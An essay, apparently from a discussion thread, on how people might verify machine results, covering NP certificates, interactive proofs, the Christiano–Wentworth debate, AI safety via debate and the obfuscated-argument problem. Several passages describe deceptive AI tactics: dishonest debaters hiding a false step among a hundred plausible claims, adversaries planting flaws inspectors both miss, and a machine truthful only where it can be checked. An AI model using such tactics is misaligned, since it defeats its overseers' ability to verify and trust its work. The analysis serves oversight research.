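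Another commenter put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that human minds can reach every height. That seems fair, but samuelshadrach claims only that they can reach a lot of them. Anyone who expects machine discoveries to be mostly incomprehensible is also making a large claim. We don't need to assign a burden of proof here because, unlike a court, we don't have to reach a verdict when the evidence is poor. We can be unsure what share of machine discoveries would be incomprehensible.

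### Following, understanding and checking

Understanding a result can mean following how a search found it or knowing why it is true. People can sometimes do one without the other, and they can often check a result without doing either.

| Result | Following how the search found it | Understanding why it holds | Checking that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's proof about primes | No record of how he thought of it | Yes | Yes, in a minute |
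| Middle of the two-bishop ending | Yes, by retrograde analysis | Not so far | Yes, with a program |
| Cap set of 512 lists | In outline | Partly | Yes, with a program |
| AlphaZero's choice of a chess move | In outline | Sometimes | Rarely, except near the end of a game |
| Claim that encainide saves lives | Yes | Doctors wrongly thought so | Only with a trial, which refuted it |

The last row shows the danger of relying on understanding alone. The doctors had an explanation they could easily follow, but patients died because it was incomplete.

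Someone who can follow exactly how a machine reached a result can always check it by repeating the work, so checking never has to take more computing than finding the result did. But repeating the work doesn't help a person who has less computing available than the machine used. Whether that person can check the result then depends largely on whether there is a way to do it with less computing.

### When checking is cheaper than finding

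For a problem in NP, every correct "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. If the question is whether a tour of a given length exists, for example, such a tour is a certificate. If P ≠ NP, finding a certificate can be far harder than checking it, at least in the worst case. The worst case may be rare. Gwern notes that programs solve logical puzzles with millions of conditions, although such puzzles are NP-hard in general.

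Without the certificate, the same answer may be hard to check. Multiplying the primes 89 and 97 gives 8,633. Someone who sees only 8,633 and wants to know whether it is a product of two primes would have to try the 23 smaller primes before reaching 89. With primes of 300 digits each, the search would be hopeless. Such a number is easy to make but hard to recognise. However, whoever made it knows its factors and can share them so that others can check it quickly.

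Claims about every possible case, such as "this program never gives a wrong answer", are harder to certify. If the program's input is two 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and a million tests cover one in 18 trillion of them. Some such claims have short proofs, like the one for the tour of six cities. Most computer scientists expect that others have no short proof, a conjecture written as NP ≠ co-NP.

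The best move in chess involves claims of this kind at every turn, because a good move has to have an answer to every reply. For chess on boards of any size, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to find out who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, as the hardness of the travelling salesman problem does. In the jargon, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Checking that a proposed move is best is in general as hard as finding it, because the checker has to know what the other moves are worth. (The result concerns growth, so it has no direct bearing on the ordinary board of 64 squares.)

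### Wentworth and Christiano

In 2022 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, wrote that checking a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could never have come up with. Checking that general relativity explains the known facts is easier than inventing the theory. Anyone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works, even if they don't know how to build one.

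John Wentworth replied that this intuition comes from looking at problems in NP, which by definition have easily checked answers. His counterexample was the problem of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. This is easy, since the program can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano was not convinced. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and can't tell whether one of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, he can ask for a taller one. Similarly, if he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he receives does, he can send it back. The buyer can insist on a program that comes with a convincing reason to believe it halts, without being able to judge every possible program.

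Wentworth worried most about an adversary, who will look for work that seems fine to the buyer but isn't. He argued that it's easier to write secure software than to verify that somebody else's is secure. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. He also thought that judging an expert takes expertise, since an outsider doesn't know which questions to ask. A customer may see that a program runs without noticing that no other programmer could maintain it.

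Christiano agreed that a hidden flaw can be very hard to find, but argued that it is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that a second AI system could do this. If Alice claims that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

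Wentworth answered that we would not notice flaws that nobody can recognise, so having seen none is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano replied that some flaws are harder to recognise than others, so we can look for ones that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. He argued that if unrecognisable flaws were common, we would expect to find many that are very hard, but still possible, to recognise.

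Another commenter pointed out a problem that Christiano's answer leaves open. People can fix one flaw after another without knowing whether any remain. One way to estimate how many remain is to compare what two inspectors find. Suppose the first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 50, with 35 on both lists. The second inspector found 35 of the first one's 40, or 87.5 per cent. If he found the same share of all the flaws, there are about 57. Together the inspectors found 55, so they missed about two. This estimate assumes that flaws one inspector misses are no harder than average for the other to find, and an adversary would try to violate that assumption by hiding flaws that both will miss.

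### The moons of Neptune

In a related exchange, one commenter asked for an example of useful knowledge that is not far easier to verify now than it was to acquire. Another had suggested the best move in chess, and perhaps philosophy, where a good argument needs an answer to every counterargument and to every reply that follows. The first commenter was unconvinced, arguing that a chess move is hardly useful knowledge if the only reason for calling it best is that someone has tried all the others, because nobody can generalise from it.

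Somebody then suggested the photographs of Neptune's moons as an example, since checking them would take another space probe. The first commenter replied that we could more easily look at the moons through a telescope or predict their positions from the laws of physics. Those are good ways to check the moons' orbits, but the probe also photographed dark geysers on Triton, the largest moon, which are hard to confirm with a telescope on Earth. Historical facts can be even harder to check, because something any witness could have seen at the time may be impossible to verify now.

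We believe the photographs mainly because we trust the probe, which has no motives and is too simple to deceive anyone. The commenter who raised the example pointed out that we lose this reason if our only source is a machine with its own aims. A mathematical claim can come with its evidence, so it doesn't matter who makes it, but we can usually trust a report of an observation only as much as we trust the observer and the instruments.

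### Checking by asking questions

A certificate is a message that the checker reads without any further exchange. If the checker can also ask randomly chosen questions, it can verify much more. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof.

Suppose a lamp lights if at least one of two switches is on. If x and y represent the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off, then x + y − xy equals 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it isn't. A prover claims that all four combinations of switch settings light the lamp, but only three do.

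1. The checker asks for the total over y as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, making 3. To support the claim of 4, the prover has to lie, perhaps with 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 15, and the true one gives 8. The prover now has to defend 15.
3. The checker asks for a formula in y, with x fixed at 7. The true formula is 7 − 6y. The prover needs values that add up to 15 when y is 0 and 1, so he offers 7 + y.
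4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 10. The checker puts 7 and 3 into the original formula and gets 7 + 3 − 21 = −11, which exposes the lie.

The method works because two different straight lines meet at no more than one point. A false formula therefore agrees with the true one for at most one value of the random number. If the checker picks from a million numbers, the false formula has at most a one in a million chance of matching the true one in each round.

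With two switches, trying all four settings would be quicker. With 30 switches there are about a billion settings, but the checker needs only 30 rounds and one calculation with the formula. More complicated formulas give curves instead of straight lines, and because two curves can meet at several points, the checker picks from a larger range. The prover can also use the method to show that no setting satisfies a condition, which is a claim about every case.

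By 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, had shown that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes determining who wins many games of limited length. In principle, then, a person with a modest computer could check a machine's answers to questions that no person could answer. But the claim must be mathematically exact, and the machine proving it may need an enormous amount of computing.

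### Debate between two machines

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a version of this method for questions that are not formulas, which are most of the questions people want answered. Two AI systems argue for different answers and point out the flaws in each other's case, and a person decides who wins.

A game between two perfect players shows why debate might help. Suppose the players disagree about whether White can win from a certain position. A spectator who knows only the rules can ask them to play it out. The game follows only one line through the tree of moves, but its result settles the question because both players choose the best move at every turn. Irving and his colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps could in theory get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE.

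"AI safety via debate" (2018) describes a test on handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that was given only six pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help.

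These results are encouraging, but in both experiments the debaters' advantage was that they could see something hidden from the judge. A judge who can read the whole argument but cannot follow it faces a different problem.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more serious weakness. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible parts, so that neither side can find the wrong one.

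Suppose the debate is about a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges, saying of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the hundred claims is false, because only the smaller of the two primes has to be in the list. The honest debater knows from a quick test that the number is not prime, but has no way to find out which claim is false. If he picks one at random, he has a 1 per cent chance of being right. (Here he could present the quick test instead, but other false arguments may have no such shortcut.)

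In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain conditions. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. The prover then picks one of the estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. In the example, an honest estimator would give each of the hundred claims a probability of 99 per cent. Together, these estimates imply that one claim is false, which supports the right answer. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't find an estimate to attack, and the honest side can win without finding the flaw.

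A dishonest estimator could, however, use the same trick against a true claim. If the number were prime, all hundred claims would be certain, but the estimator could give each one 99 per cent. Each estimate would be off by only one percentage point, which is very hard to expose, but together the errors would reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that an honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates are slightly off. An argument that needs every one of a hundred claims is unstable, but one that rests on several independent kinds of evidence may be stable.

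The method also needs a judge who is right about the smallest claims. Under these assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computing as the opponent. This is a mathematical result about ideal debaters, and nobody knows how many real scientific arguments are stable. Long proofs often aren't stable, because one false lemma can invalidate the whole proof. This matters less in mathematics, since a proof assistant can check every step.

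### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram argues that some results have no explanation shorter than the calculation that produces them. His best-known example is rule 30, a simple program that works on a row of black and white cells. In each new row, a cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's previous colour if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour was black. Otherwise it copies its left-hand neighbour's previous colour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, and so on, without any obvious pattern. Nobody knows how to find its billionth colour without doing most of the work of calculating the rows.

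He calls a process like this computationally irreducible, meaning that no person or machine can learn its outcome without going through the steps. Since he thinks such processes are everywhere in nature, he concludes that AI will never completely solve science. Science is possible because there are also "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of a system that we can predict with much less computation than the system itself performs.

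Wolfram tested a neural network on a program of the same general kind as rule 30. After training on 32 million examples, it continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. The network was small, with about 800,000 parameters, and its failure does not prove that there is no shortcut. Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible, and the general principle Wolfram argues from is an unproven hypothesis.

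If he is right, irreducibility limits machines as much as people. A machine would get ahead of us by finding pockets of reducibility that we have missed, which people might or might not be able to understand. But irreducibility does not prevent checking, because someone who has run a very long calculation can use relatives of the method with the lamp to convince a checker of the result, and the checker does far less work than the calculation took. People could therefore be sure of the billionth colour even though they have no better reason for it than the calculation.

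### Steering people and predicting distant effects

None of these methods helps much with two examples that Manheim raised in the original discussion. One was a machine that manipulates people so well that it can bring about any social outcome. The other was a treatment for ageing whose effects a machine would have to predict without decades-long trials. He observed that no search with exact evaluation is feasible in the social case, but thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine might succeed anyway.

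A long social plan is less difficult for a machine that can watch how people respond and adjust, because it does not need to predict every step correctly in advance. Gwern quotes a remark, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict whatever is stable and control whatever is not. Competent politicians and salesmen already work this way, correcting mistakes as they appear.

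People would find it hard to check such a machine's advice, because they would see what happened but not what would have happened if they had done something else. For decisions that come up often, such as how to word a letter about vaccination, they can randomly assign people to different versions and compare the results, but a country that reforms its constitution has no comparison group.

People might judge a machine's predictions about effects decades ahead by its record on shorter ones. Suppose it makes 30 shorter predictions, each with 90 per cent confidence, and we require at least 25 to come true. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time would pass about 93 per cent of the time, while one that is right only 70 per cent of the time would pass about 8 per cent of the time. This test is easy to run and informative for predictions that come due within a year. It gives much weaker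 evidence about what a drug will do in 30 years, because slow effects may have different causes from fast ones. A deceptive machine could also be accurate about everything people were able to check and give false predictions only about the rest.
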